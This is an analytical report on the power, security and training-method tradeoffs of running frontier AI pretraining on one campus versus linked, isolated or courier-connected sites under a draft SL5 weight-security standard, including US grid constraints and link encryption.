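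By Epoch AI's figures for power per chip, 100,000 chips need about 270 megawatts of facility power, well below the 1.2 gigawatts planned for Abilene. So pretraining for one of the most capable models of 2026 seems to have fitted comfortably on one campus, though OpenAI may have used other sites for reinforcement learning or for generating data.

Google Cloud advertises a network that can join 134,000 of Google's own AI chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. A run that used all of them would be far larger than Astra's. But the advertised maximum is only what the equipment should be able to do, so it shouldn't be counted with completed runs such as Gemini Ultra's.

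The evidence supports synchronous training across a few sites, and the longest well-measured case used about 3,000 chips. A run with millions of chips at 23 sites exists only as a calculation. There is no obvious physical reason it would fail, but the best-funded developers have apparently not needed to try it.

### Why developers would still prefer one campus

Epoch AI doesn't think linked sites are better than a single campus that is big enough. It expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and link them only when they run out of alternatives, probably for runs above 10 gigawatts. Even then, it expects each site to have between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts, and its example of 23 small sites is more a stress test than a recommendation.

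Every added site and cable is another thing that can break. Microsoft chose its Atlanta location partly because the grid there can supply power 99.99% of the time, which let it do without backup generators for the AI chips. If a 100-day run used 23 equally reliable sites whose failures were unrelated, at least one site would be without power for a total of about five and a half hours. At 99.9% reliability, the total would be about 55 hours. In a strictly synchronous run, the other sites would have to stop during each outage, and restarting from the last checkpoint would take more time. Better software could let the remaining sites carry on, but developers would have to write it and check that it doesn't damage the model.

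Slow sites, like broken ones, cause trouble. Patel and colleagues point out that one chip running 10% slow holds back an entire synchronous run by 10%. Differences in size are easier to handle, since a campus with three-quarters as many chips can take three-quarters as much data and its gradient can be given less weight in the average. The same adjustment would help when a local utility asks one site to cut its power use for a few hours.

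A lab building at 23 sites also has to get permits from 23 sets of local officials, find skilled workers in each place, and run cables across state lines. This uses up some of the time saved by seeking less power at each site. A lab linking two or three large campuses would have much less of this work, and it's hard to see why anyone would choose 23 sites if three were enough.

In the long run, the most important objection to linking sites may be that it limits which training methods a lab can use. Any method that works across linked sites also works on one campus, but some methods work only on one campus. A better method might need the chips to exchange data hundreds of times per step, and a lab with chips in 23 places couldn't use it at full scale. Current trends favor linked sites, since labs are spending more of their computing on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Epoch AI warns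 that a single new technique could reverse this, and the buildings would still be where they are now.

Linking sites lets a lab keep expanding after the first training run by adding another campus whenever it finds the power, while a single campus eventually fills its land or its grid connection. This might justify considerable extra engineering for a developer that expects to need several times more computing every two years.

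Epoch AI's $410 million network budget doesn't cover security measures such as encryption or guards. A lab worried about theft would have to harden all 23 sites and protect 4,800 kilometers of cable, with an amplifier hut every 60 to 100 kilometers. This could easily cost more than the network itself, though a lab that can spend $240 billion on data centers and chips may be able to afford it. More spending would not resolve the conflict with the draft standard's cap on outgoing data, because each link in Epoch AI's ring could carry a complete copy of the weights in about a fifth of a second.

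## The case for dividing the work among isolated sites

The compromise between one campus and several linked ones is to use several isolated sites. If the lab could change its training methods so that the sites rarely need to exchange data, it could use the power of several campuses without building the fast link that would be most useful to a thief.

In the ambitious version, several sites pretrain the same model and exchange updates only occasionally, perhaps by carrying them on drives. The modest version keeps pretraining on one campus and moves other jobs elsewhere.

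### Training alone for hundreds of steps

In ordinary training, every copy of the model is identical after every step. Low-communication training gives this up. The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights) and exchanging nothing.
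3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives its net change for the round.
4. The sites average their net changes. A second, "outer" optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

With K sites, the exchange at the end of a round is

Δ = [(w_old − w₁) + (w_old − w₂) + … + (w_old − w_K)] / K

m_new = β × m_old + Δ

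w_new = w_old − γ × (Δ + β × m_new)

Here w₁ is the list of weights at the first site after its H steps, Δ is the average net change across sites, and γ sets how far the shared model moves. The term m carries over changes from earlier rounds, and β sets how quickly their influence fades. This helps the model keep moving in directions that are consistent across rounds. If γ is 1 and β is 0, the outer optimizer averages the sites' weights.

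The net change has one number per weight, so each exchange is as large as a gradient. The sites send less data because they exchange less often. With H at 500, they exchange once every 500 steps and send 1/500 as much data as in ordinary training.

The copies differ after the first local step and keep drifting apart until the next exchange, so this method isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training may become unstable if exchanges fail, because the exchanges remove the differences between copies.

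Douillard and colleagues first trained a model of 150 million weights in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued with DiLoCo, using eight groups of chips for 128 rounds of 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data in batches eight times as large. Ordinary training with eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

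They also tried intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at 50.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested intervals of up to 300 steps between synchronizations and found that longer ones hurt large models less than small ones. This is probably the most favorable finding so far for sealed sites, since frontier models are very large.

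The number of sites matters too. For a model of 2.4 billion weights with an exchange every 30 steps, Charles and colleagues found that two copies predicted text slightly better than ordinary training, while eight had a 1.1% higher loss (the error in the model's predictions). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as giving up a third of the computing. A lab using this method should therefore prefer two or three big sites to 23 small ones.

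### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the slowest one at each exchange. Google DeepMind's newest version, from April 2026, avoids this. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups of chips, called learners, that each train their own copy of the model at their own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects their weights, merges them and sends back the result. It waits only briefly for slower learners and gives more influence to those that have processed more data.

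The software divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece per step, so each piece gets updated every 24 steps. This spreads the traffic evenly, and the data travels while the chips compute.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model of 12 billion weights with eight learners spread across four US regions. The links between sites ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly provide. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center, and more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronous training over the same links. The paper concedes that the second comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large synchronous run would have arranged more bandwidth.

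The announcement also puts the required bandwidth at 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-weight model spread over eight data centers, and the lower one applies when the learners compress each number in their updates to four bits. Without compression, the requirement is 3.3 gigabits per second. Four-bit updates raised the loss of a 2-billion-weight model by only 0.09%, but two-bit updates raised it by 32%.

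The failure tests were also simulations. The team modeled 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. Ordinary training that drops failed machines and continues managed 58%, which is a fairer comparison than the 27% cited in Douillard's announcement. The 27% figure is for ordinary training that cannot continue without its failed machines.

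Quality was close to that of ordinary training. After training on a trillion tokens without failures, the 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. At 9 billion weights, the largest size at which the team compared quality, text scores were 0.2 points higher than with ordinary training and image scores were 0.9 points lower.

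The results were more mixed after the team trained the 5-billion-weight models further to work as assistants. Two models pretrained with Decoupled DiLoCo, one of them under simulated failures, scored about 18.5 on a knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary model. In math, they scored 35.4 and 28.7, compared with 23.8. These differences are hard to interpret from so few runs.

All of these runs are far below frontier scale. The 5-billion-weight run took about 3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as many, and Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would take more than a million times as many.

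Independent groups have also trained models over the internet with similar methods. One of the largest is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the company Prime Intellect, whose training sites exchanged updates every 100 steps. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that such projects used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models. It attributed this mainly to a shortage of chips and thought that frontier-scale training over the internet was probably technically feasible. A leading lab has the chips, so the small size of these projects is only weak evidence that the method would fail at scale.

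### From slow links to couriers

Low-communication training needs much less bandwidth between sites, but it still conflicts with the bandwidth cap, because a thief can copy the weights over the link in the time it takes to send one update.

Epoch AI's hypothetical run would train a model with 72 trillion weights. With updates compressed to four bits per weight, exchanging all of them every 24 steps, as Decoupled DiLoCo does, would require 2.5 terabits per second. At that rate, a thief could send out a four-bit copy of the model in under two minutes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites would need less bandwidth, and the theft would take 40 minutes. For theft to take six months, the sites could exchange updates only twice a year.

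That leaves encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues had reinforcement learning in mind when they floated the idea of daily exchanges, but pretraining is the harder test, so it is worth trying the numbers there first:

72 trillion weights × 2 bytes = 144 terabytes

86,400 seconds per day / 4.8 seconds per step = 18,000 steps per day

A courier could easily carry the data. Five 30-terabyte drives would hold 144 terabytes and fit in a briefcase. Delivering that much each day would match a link of 13 gigabits per second, more than Google DeepMind used between its four regions.

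The 18,000-step interval is a problem because all the published intervals are far shorter than a day. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026), one of the most recent studies, exchanges updates every 32 steps by default.

| Training run | Steps between exchanges | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 24 | Up to 12 billion |
| Jovanović and colleagues | 32 by default | Up to 823 million |
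| Charles and colleagues | 30 in most tests, 300 at most | Up to 10 billion, at 30 steps |
| INTELLECT-1 | 100 | 10 billion |
| Douillard and colleagues | 500 in the main test, 2,000 at most | 150 million |
| Daily courier, hypothetical run | 18,000 | 72 trillion |

A daily exchange would happen one-ninth as often as the least frequent one in the table, with a model almost half a million times larger. Research doesn't seem to be moving toward daily exchanges, either. Jovanović and colleagues leave the tuning of very long intervals to future work, as does *AutoLoCo* (2026), which reduced communication by 27% compared with DiLoCo by varying the interval during training.

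A daily courier looks much more workable if we count the exchanges instead of the training steps between them. A 100-day run would have 100 exchanges, and the original DiLoCo experiment had 128. The published tests don't settle whether what matters is the share of training between exchanges, in which case a day may be about right, or the number of steps, in which case a day is probably far too long.

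A lab could also take fewer, larger steps. If it had three equal sites and each processed a full batch of 1.1 billion tokens by itself, a step would take 14.4 seconds, which allows 6,000 steps a day. But the three sites together would use 3.3 billion tokens per step, well past the point where Epoch AI expects larger batches to stop helping. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, so the waste might be smaller than Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

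Travel time is a separate problem. Suppose that copying the drives, moving them, merging the updates and returning the result takes 12 hours. If the chips wait, they sit idle for 12 hours after every 24 hours of training, and a 100-day run takes 150 days. If they keep working, each site receives a merged model that is 9,000 steps out of date. Decoupled DiLoCo allows a delay of two steps, and the earlier work it builds on found that delays did little harm only when they were small.

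A lab could test all of this without trucks. It could train several copies of a mid-sized model in one data center, hold back their updates for 18,000 steps, delay the merged result by another 9,000, and measure how much worse the model gets.

### Reinforcement learning with daily deliveries

Reinforcement learning suits couriers better, partly because its steps are slower. In the *TensorHub* test, a step took about a minute. At that pace, training would make about 1,440 updates a day, close to what researchers have already tried.

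*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a modified version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, that can learn from attempts generated many updates earlier. The model generated a large set of attempts at math problems, and the trainer then made 1,024 updates before refreshing the weights used for generation. The full run of 4,096 updates needed only four such refreshes. Each update used a batch of only 32, so a frontier run might behave differently.

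Developers are usually much more cautious. According to Epoch AI, those who let attempts lag behind the trainer often allow a gap of only two to five steps. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) also warns that delayed synchronization can make learning worse, because the model generating the attempts no longer matches the one being trained.

A lab could train on its main campus and send drives with fresh weights to the generating sites every morning. The sites would send their attempts back as text. If 100,000 copies of the model each wrote 50 tokens per second, a day's output would be about 1.7 terabytes, which fits on one drive.

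Thiergart and colleagues consider a more demanding setup in which several sites train and then merge their updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) presents its experiments as the first known demonstration that DiLoCo-style reinforcement learning works for language models, again on math problems.

Another finding in the same paper may matter more for security. Updates in reinforcement learning are so small that, after rounding, most weights don't change from one version to the next. Sending only the changed values cut traffic to the generating machines more than a hundredfold and still reproduced the weights exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction.

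An update of this kind is much smaller than the model, so a link could be too slow for stealing the model but fast enough for training. A trillion-weight model would take 185 days to steal through a one-megabit cap, but an update a hundredth as large would take under two days to send. The draft seems to allow transfers that fit under the cap, as long as they don't use a direct link between enclaves. This size advantage would shrink if the lab exchanged updates less often, because more weights change over a day than in a single update. Even so, this looks more promising for pretraining than daily drives, and the draft doesn't discuss it.

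### Which work can leave the campus

The modest version of the compromise needs no new training method. The lab keeps pretraining on its best-powered campus and moves whatever other work it can to other sites. Where each job can go depends mainly on whether it needs the frontier weights.

| Work | Needs the frontier weights? | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Yes, refreshed regularly | Another sealed enclave |
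| Scoring attempts by running tests or checking answers | No, unless the frontier model is the judge | Any protected site |
| Writing synthetic training data | Only if the frontier model writes it | An enclave, or any protected site if a weaker model writes it |
| Fine-tuning the frontier model or studying its internal workings | Yes, but one delivery may be enough | Another sealed enclave |
| Testing new training methods on small models | No | Any protected site |
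| Cleaning and filtering training data | Usually not | Any protected site |

Unfortunately, some of the most compute-intensive work on this list requires the model's weights. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning, the machines generating attempts at tasks used four times as much computing as the machines doing the training. A frontier lab with the same ratio could move four-fifths of its reinforcement learning computing off the main campus, but only to sites with their own regularly updated copies of the model.

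Scoring is easier to separate. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes recent systems that already use separate services for generation, scoring, training and the software environments where the model practices. A site that runs a model's code and reports whether it passed the tests never receives the weights. But if a task requires many short exchanges between the model and its environment, each one has to cross the enclave boundary, and some of that traffic may be better kept inside.

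Experiments on weaker models are the best candidates to move. Under the draft, they could run outside the Weight Enclaves, at sites that could share encrypted network links. These sites would still need strong protection, because the experiments reveal the lab's research ideas. The lab would also have to repeat the most important tests inside an enclave, because some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one.

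Moving other work off the campus frees power for the biggest training run. If half the chips on a one-gigawatt campus were running small experiments, sending those experiments elsewhere would double the computing power available for pretraining. This option runs out once a single pretraining run uses the whole campus.

### Copies and drives as targets

Sealing the sites doesn't reduce the number of copies of the weights, and every site that holds a copy would need the full set of SL5 protections. The computers that merge the updates also hold a copy. It would be a serious mistake for a lab to treat them as ordinary servers just because they need no AI chips.

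Thieves could also target the drives. With three training sites, one of which merges the updates, couriers would take two sets of drives to the merging site and two sets away from it each day, or 400 shipments in a 100-day run. A thief who stole a drive holding only one round's net change would also need the weights from the start of that round to get a working model. But a thief with one old copy of the weights and every later merged update could reconstruct the newest version. Decoupled DiLoCo sends the weights themselves, so a lab adapting it for couriers would be safer sending the changes instead.

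Encryption helps a great deal, because a stolen drive is useless without its key. The lab can keep the key away from the courier and release it only after the drive arrives intact. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" during transport but doesn't specify them. It also requires two people, at least one with the highest clearance, to authorize sensitive operations on the weights. At four shipments a day, this would become a regular job for some of the lab's most trusted staff.

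Daily shipments also weaken one of the simplest defenses of a sealed campus. If nobody has a reason to leave with a large drive, guards can stop anyone who tries. Once drives go out every day, the guards have to check that each one is authorized, properly encrypted and going to the right place, and an insider could disguise a theft as a routine shipment.

Drives arriving from other sites could carry sabotaged updates. An update is a list of trillions of numbers that nobody can check by reading. Software can reject an update that differs wildly from the others, but subtle tampering would be much harder to detect. If an attacker took control of one site, its updates could damage the model at every other site, even without a network connection between them.

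## How much power a single campus can get

Couriers and long-distance links are worth using only if a lab's largest training run needs more power than its largest campus can supply. As of November 2026, there was no public sign that this had happened. Pretraining for GPT-6 Astra used roughly 270 megawatts of facility power, and at least three campuses could already supply four times that.

The largest existing campus is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene had 824. The largest planned campus is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. The next four planned sites,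 all due by the end of 2028, range from 1,531 to 1,925 megawatts.

A campus also has to power its cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. That gives New Carlisle about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power today and Fairwater about 2.7 gigawatts in 2028.

Companies rarely publish these numbers, so Epoch AI estimates many of them from satellite photographs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the fans outside a building show roughly how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which would put Fairwater between 1.9 and 3.8 gigawatts of facility power. The database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing, but Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first,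 and a much larger site's cooling equipment would be hard to hide.

A single training run may get only part of a campus's power, because companies can share a site. SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2, for example. The ranking of campuses depends on what counts as one campus. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes an alternative count that groups Google's neighboring campuses together, which puts the company's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top. A lab probably couldn't treat either cluster as one facility under the draft SL5 standard.

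### Supply against demand

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site rose from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, growing 3.3 times a year. The trend is based on only ten records, and when Epoch AI randomly varied the data to reflect its uncertainty, yearly growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times.

Power has grown more slowly than computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the single-site power record doubles every ten months, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. The efficiency of AI hardware also improves by roughly 40% a year, which accounts for the difference, since 2.3 × 1.4 is about 3.2.

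Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, although New Carlisle has more power. Epoch AI projected about 1.1 million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2 in July 2026 and expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. The capacity of the largest campus should then more than triple within a few months, as a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaches 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana reaches 3.7 million around January 2028.

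On the demand side, Epoch AI bases its forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030 on three trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI expects that each year training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold, the efficiency of leading chips will keep improving by about 40%, and training runs will get 10 to 20% longer. At the midpoints of these ranges, the power a training run needs grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, a year.

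The length of training runs may be the least certain assumption. Runs used to get 26 to 50% longer each year, which held down power demand because the same chips could do more computation. Many runs now last over 100 days, and labs don't want to wait much longer because their methods are changing so quickly. If runs stop getting longer, labs could add chips faster or let compute grow more slowly, and it isn't clear which they would choose. Epoch AI also didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply the electricity, so the upper end of the range is closer to the power labs would want than to what they would get.

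The forecast dates from August 2025, and no newer one for single runs seems to have replaced it. Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a round figure of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. EPRI, the power-industry research institute that worked on the forecast with Epoch AI, published new scenarios in 2026, but they cover all US data centers (Mytton, *AI data center energy in 2026*).

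The rough estimates for each year come from working backward from 4 gigawatts, assuming power grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, and from 16 gigawatts, assuming a factor of 2.9. All figures in the table are facility power.

| Middle of the year | Largest run, low path | Largest run, high path | Largest campus in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.17 gigawatts | 0.23 gigawatts | 1.2 gigawatts (November) |
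| 2027 | 0.38 gigawatts | 0.66 gigawatts | At least 1.2 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 0.83 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts | 2.7 gigawatts |
| 2029 | 1.8 gigawatts | 5.5 gigawatts | Nothing larger tracked yet |
| 2030 | 4 gigawatts | 16 gigawatts | Nothing larger tracked yet |

Astra's 270 megawatts is slightly above the high path for 2026, so the forecast doesn't look exaggerated so far. If nobody builds a campus larger than Fairwater, demand would exceed Fairwater's capacity between late 2028 and the beginning of 2030. Applying the same growth rates to Astra's figure instead gives late 2028 to mid-2029.

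Demand grows so fast that misjudging Fairwater's size by a factor of 1.4 moves the date when demand passes the campus's capacity by only four or five months. If half the campus were used for other work, demand would pass the remaining half eight to eleven months earlier. A 5-gigawatt campus would be enough through mid-2030 on the low path, but only until mid-2029 on the high one.

Another Epoch AI estimate, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), suggests an earlier date. It projected that the largest run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2. That now looks too high. If Astra used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 100,000 of them would equal only about 250,000 H100s, so the largest run would have to grow tenfold in about a year and a half to reach the projection. The campuses due that winter could still hold a run of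 that size.

### Why a bigger campus is hard to power

In 2024 John Ketchum, who runs NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt, but that five would "take some work" and ten would take more. Epoch AI, which reports the remark, lists several reasons why larger sites are harder to power.

One constraint is the interconnection queue. Before a large customer can connect, engineers at the utility or grid operator must simulate how the new load would affect nearby lines and substations, then decide what to upgrade and who should pay. For requests above 200 megawatts, this takes over 55 months (about 4.6 years). Construction is usually faster. The campuses that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from groundbreaking to one gigawatt of facility power. A developer could therefore finish the buildings well before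 the grid could power them.

Transmission lines are a more physical constraint. The highest-capacity corridors in the US, which carry two 765-kilovolt circuits, can deliver only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A 10-gigawatt campus would need at least two such corridors, and probably a third in case one failed. China, India and the EU have direct-current lines, some of which carry over 10 gigawatts, so engineers know how to build higher-capacity lines. A US developer could avoid long lines by building next to a power plant, but Ostrovsky puts the capacity of the largest US plant at only about 7 gigawatts, and its output already has buyers.

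Utilities also worry about who will pay for all this equipment if the customer leaves. They recover the cost of lines and power plants over decades, while some of the companies asking for power are only a few years old. If AI demand fell or a tenant went bankrupt, the utility would have to find another customer for several gigawatts in the same place or pass the cost on to households. Several smaller loads in different regions are less risky because each is easier to replace. One way to reduce the risk is a large-load tariff, a set of special rates and contract terms that can require a very large customer to keep paying for capacity it no longer uses. Such tariffs are spreading as states take a more active role, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

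A very large load can also destabilize the grid. The pauses in synchronous training can make a campus's power draw rise and fall every few seconds. Batteries can smooth out these swings. Software can too, by keeping the chips busy while they wait, though this wastes some energy. Epoch AI considers training's power draw fairly predictable over hours and days, and expects inference and research to fluctuate more. A sudden disconnection is harder to deal with. If a fault cut off a 10-gigawatt campus, power plants would be producing 10 gigawatts of excess power, more than some states consume.

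### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid most of these problems by generating its own electricity, usually from natural gas. At 50% efficiency, a 10-gigawatt gas plant would burn about 1.6 billion cubic feet of gas a day, which is most of what a large interstate pipeline can carry. The developer would also need spare generators, because it couldn't draw on the grid when a turbine failed.

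Gas supply is probably not the main obstacle. *The Rise of AI*, a think-tank report from the National Center for Energy Analytics, argues that the US could technically expand gas production, pipelines and power plants enough, and that the main impediments are institutional. Turbines are harder to get than gas, since manufacturers' order books in 2025 were full for years ahead. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also found that bottlenecks in energy supply chains had tightened since the agency's previous report.

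On-site generation can power smaller data centers very quickly. xAI, now SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. It expected Colossus 2 to reach one gigawatt of facility power in 12 months, and the campus had passed one gigawatt by November 2026.

This speed may harm people living nearby. Ostrovsky describes a University of Tennessee analysis that found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after turbines arrived there. Gas turbines need air-quality permits, so local opposition can delay even a campus that draws no power from the grid. Some places have imposed moratoria on data centers, and Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46* lists a news report on lawsuits challenging the moratoria as unconstitutional.

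Anthropic has asked the US government to lease federal land for training campuses so that developers can avoid state and local zoning. It also wants faster environmental reviews, and it wants the government to be able to require grid connections for projects critical to national security. Anthropic would benefit from these changes, but its list is a useful guide to the obstacles a developer thinks the government could remove.

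### What US regulators did in 2026

On June 18, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or change their rules for very large loads within 60 days. It wanted more efficient studies, protection for other customers from the costs, and rules for data centers with their own power plants. It also asked for new kinds of service for customers that can reduce demand when the grid is short of power.

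The orders did not themselves change any rules, as Foley & Lardner points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

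PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has had the most trouble. In 2025 it could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in*. PJM proposed to curtail large loads that didn't have matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

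PJM and other major grid operators filed new proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. One year would be much shorter than 55 months, but FERC would first have to accept the proposal, and someone would still have to build any lines needed.

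The most useful change for a training campus may be "non-firm" service, which lets a grid operator cut a large load's supply when the grid is short of power. FERC has already approved this service for SPP, the operator for much of the central US. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that US grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers that agreed to throttle their chips for 22 hours a year.

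This looks very favorable for a lab, since 22 hours is only 0.25% of the year. Ostrovsky is more cautious and observes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. The 76 gigawatts are also spread across the country, so the estimate is better evidence that many medium-sized sites could get power than that one very large campus could.

Most of Texas is on its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* lists abundant natural gas and lighter regulation among the reasons companies are planning gigawatt-scale sites there. A lab that wants one very large campus may care more about which state it builds in than about what FERC decides.

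### Plans for 5 to 10 gigawatts

Some developers are planning much larger campuses. The data center builder Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt project in Wyoming with the energy company Tallgrass could eventually grow to 10 gigawatts. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than one gigawatt of off-grid generation, but such plans soon appeared. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals of 2025 were multi-gigawatt AI campuses that intended to build their own off-grid power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found the same preference among the largest proposals in the first half of 2026.

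These are proposals, and a developer can announce 10 gigawatts before ordering any turbines. Epoch AI includes a planned site in its data only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished, and no planned site that meets both conditions exceeds about 2.7 gigawatts of facility power. This doesn't rule out a 5-gigawatt campus in 2030, because the data rarely extends more than two or three years ahead, but construction would have to start soon.

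More efficient chips offer limited help, because the 4 to 16 gigawatt forecast already assumes that chips keep improving. They mainly help a lab whose campus has run out of power. By replacing its chips as better ones came out, the lab could get about 40% more computing each year from the same supply. Over two years, that would nearly double the size of its largest possible training run. At the current growth rate, however, a rival with unlimited power would increase its largest run 16 to 25 times over the same period.

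### A delay that money can shorten

Whether a campus of up to about three gigawatts can get enough power depends mostly on what the lab will pay. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including the chips. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, running one gigawatt continuously costs about $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. Paying twice as much for electricity would raise the combined five-year cost of the data center and its power by only about a tenth. A lab can therefore afford expensive turbines, batteries and spare generators if they get the campus running sooner.

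Above that size, time matters more than money. A grid request that takes 55 months and is filed in December 2026 would come through in July 2031, after the period the forecast covers. A lab that wants 5 to 10 gigawatts in one place by 2030 must already be well along in the queue, benefit from a major reform, or generate most of the power itself. Even projects under way can be delayed. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin in September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028.

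Engineers could build a 10-gigawatt campus with enough pipelines or transmission lines, and governments could remove the institutional obstacles. It would be surprising, though, if anyone managed it by 2030. Five gigawatts seems achievable for a developer that starts early and accepts on-site gas.

The SL5 Task Force wants its standard ready by 2028 or 2029. Until then, a lab with access to one of the largest campuses could probably keep its biggest pretraining run there without giving up much. The power limit will likely start to constrain such runs at about the time the standard is ready.

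## Whether links between sites can be protected from a state

Training runs could outgrow the largest campus around 2029. A lab would then have to decide whether to trust a cable that runs outside the campus. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure such a cable against a state. Their draft allows encrypted links between sites only on the outer SL5 Network, not between Weight Enclaves.

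A state could read the traffic on the cable, compromise the encryption devices or their keys, or break into one site and use the link to reach another. Encryption works well against eavesdropping, and buying the devices from two suppliers makes a compromised device less dangerous. Neither measure does much against an intruder who has already broken into one of the sites.

### Reading the traffic on the cable

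An inline network encryptor is a box installed where the cable leaves the building. It encrypts all outgoing data with a secret key, and a matching box at the other site decrypts it. The machines at both sites communicate as if over an ordinary cable. Anyone who taps the cable between the two boxes gets data that looks random.

The draft also requires encryptors to detect changes made in transit, so that nobody can alter the gradients unnoticed. NIST's *Certificate #4869*, which covers a family of encryptors from the Australian company Senetas, lists three modes of the AES cipher. Only GCM detects tampering by itself, so buyers have to choose the right setting. The same devices can also disguise traffic patterns, which might otherwise reveal something even when the content is unreadable.

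Encryption hardly slows the link. According to Senetas' *CN9000 Series*, the company's 100-gigabit encryptor adds less than two microseconds of delay. Four such devices on each of the 23 links in Epoch AI's hypothetical ring would add at most 0.2 milliseconds to the 24 milliseconds a trip around it already takes.

Even an unencrypted gradient link would be hard to spy on. Each link in that ring carries 144 terabytes every 4.8 seconds, or about 2.6 million terabytes a day, and the spy would also need an earlier copy of the weights to apply the gradients to. But a link may sometimes carry the weights themselves, for example when a site rejoins the run after a failure, so the lab still has to encrypt it.

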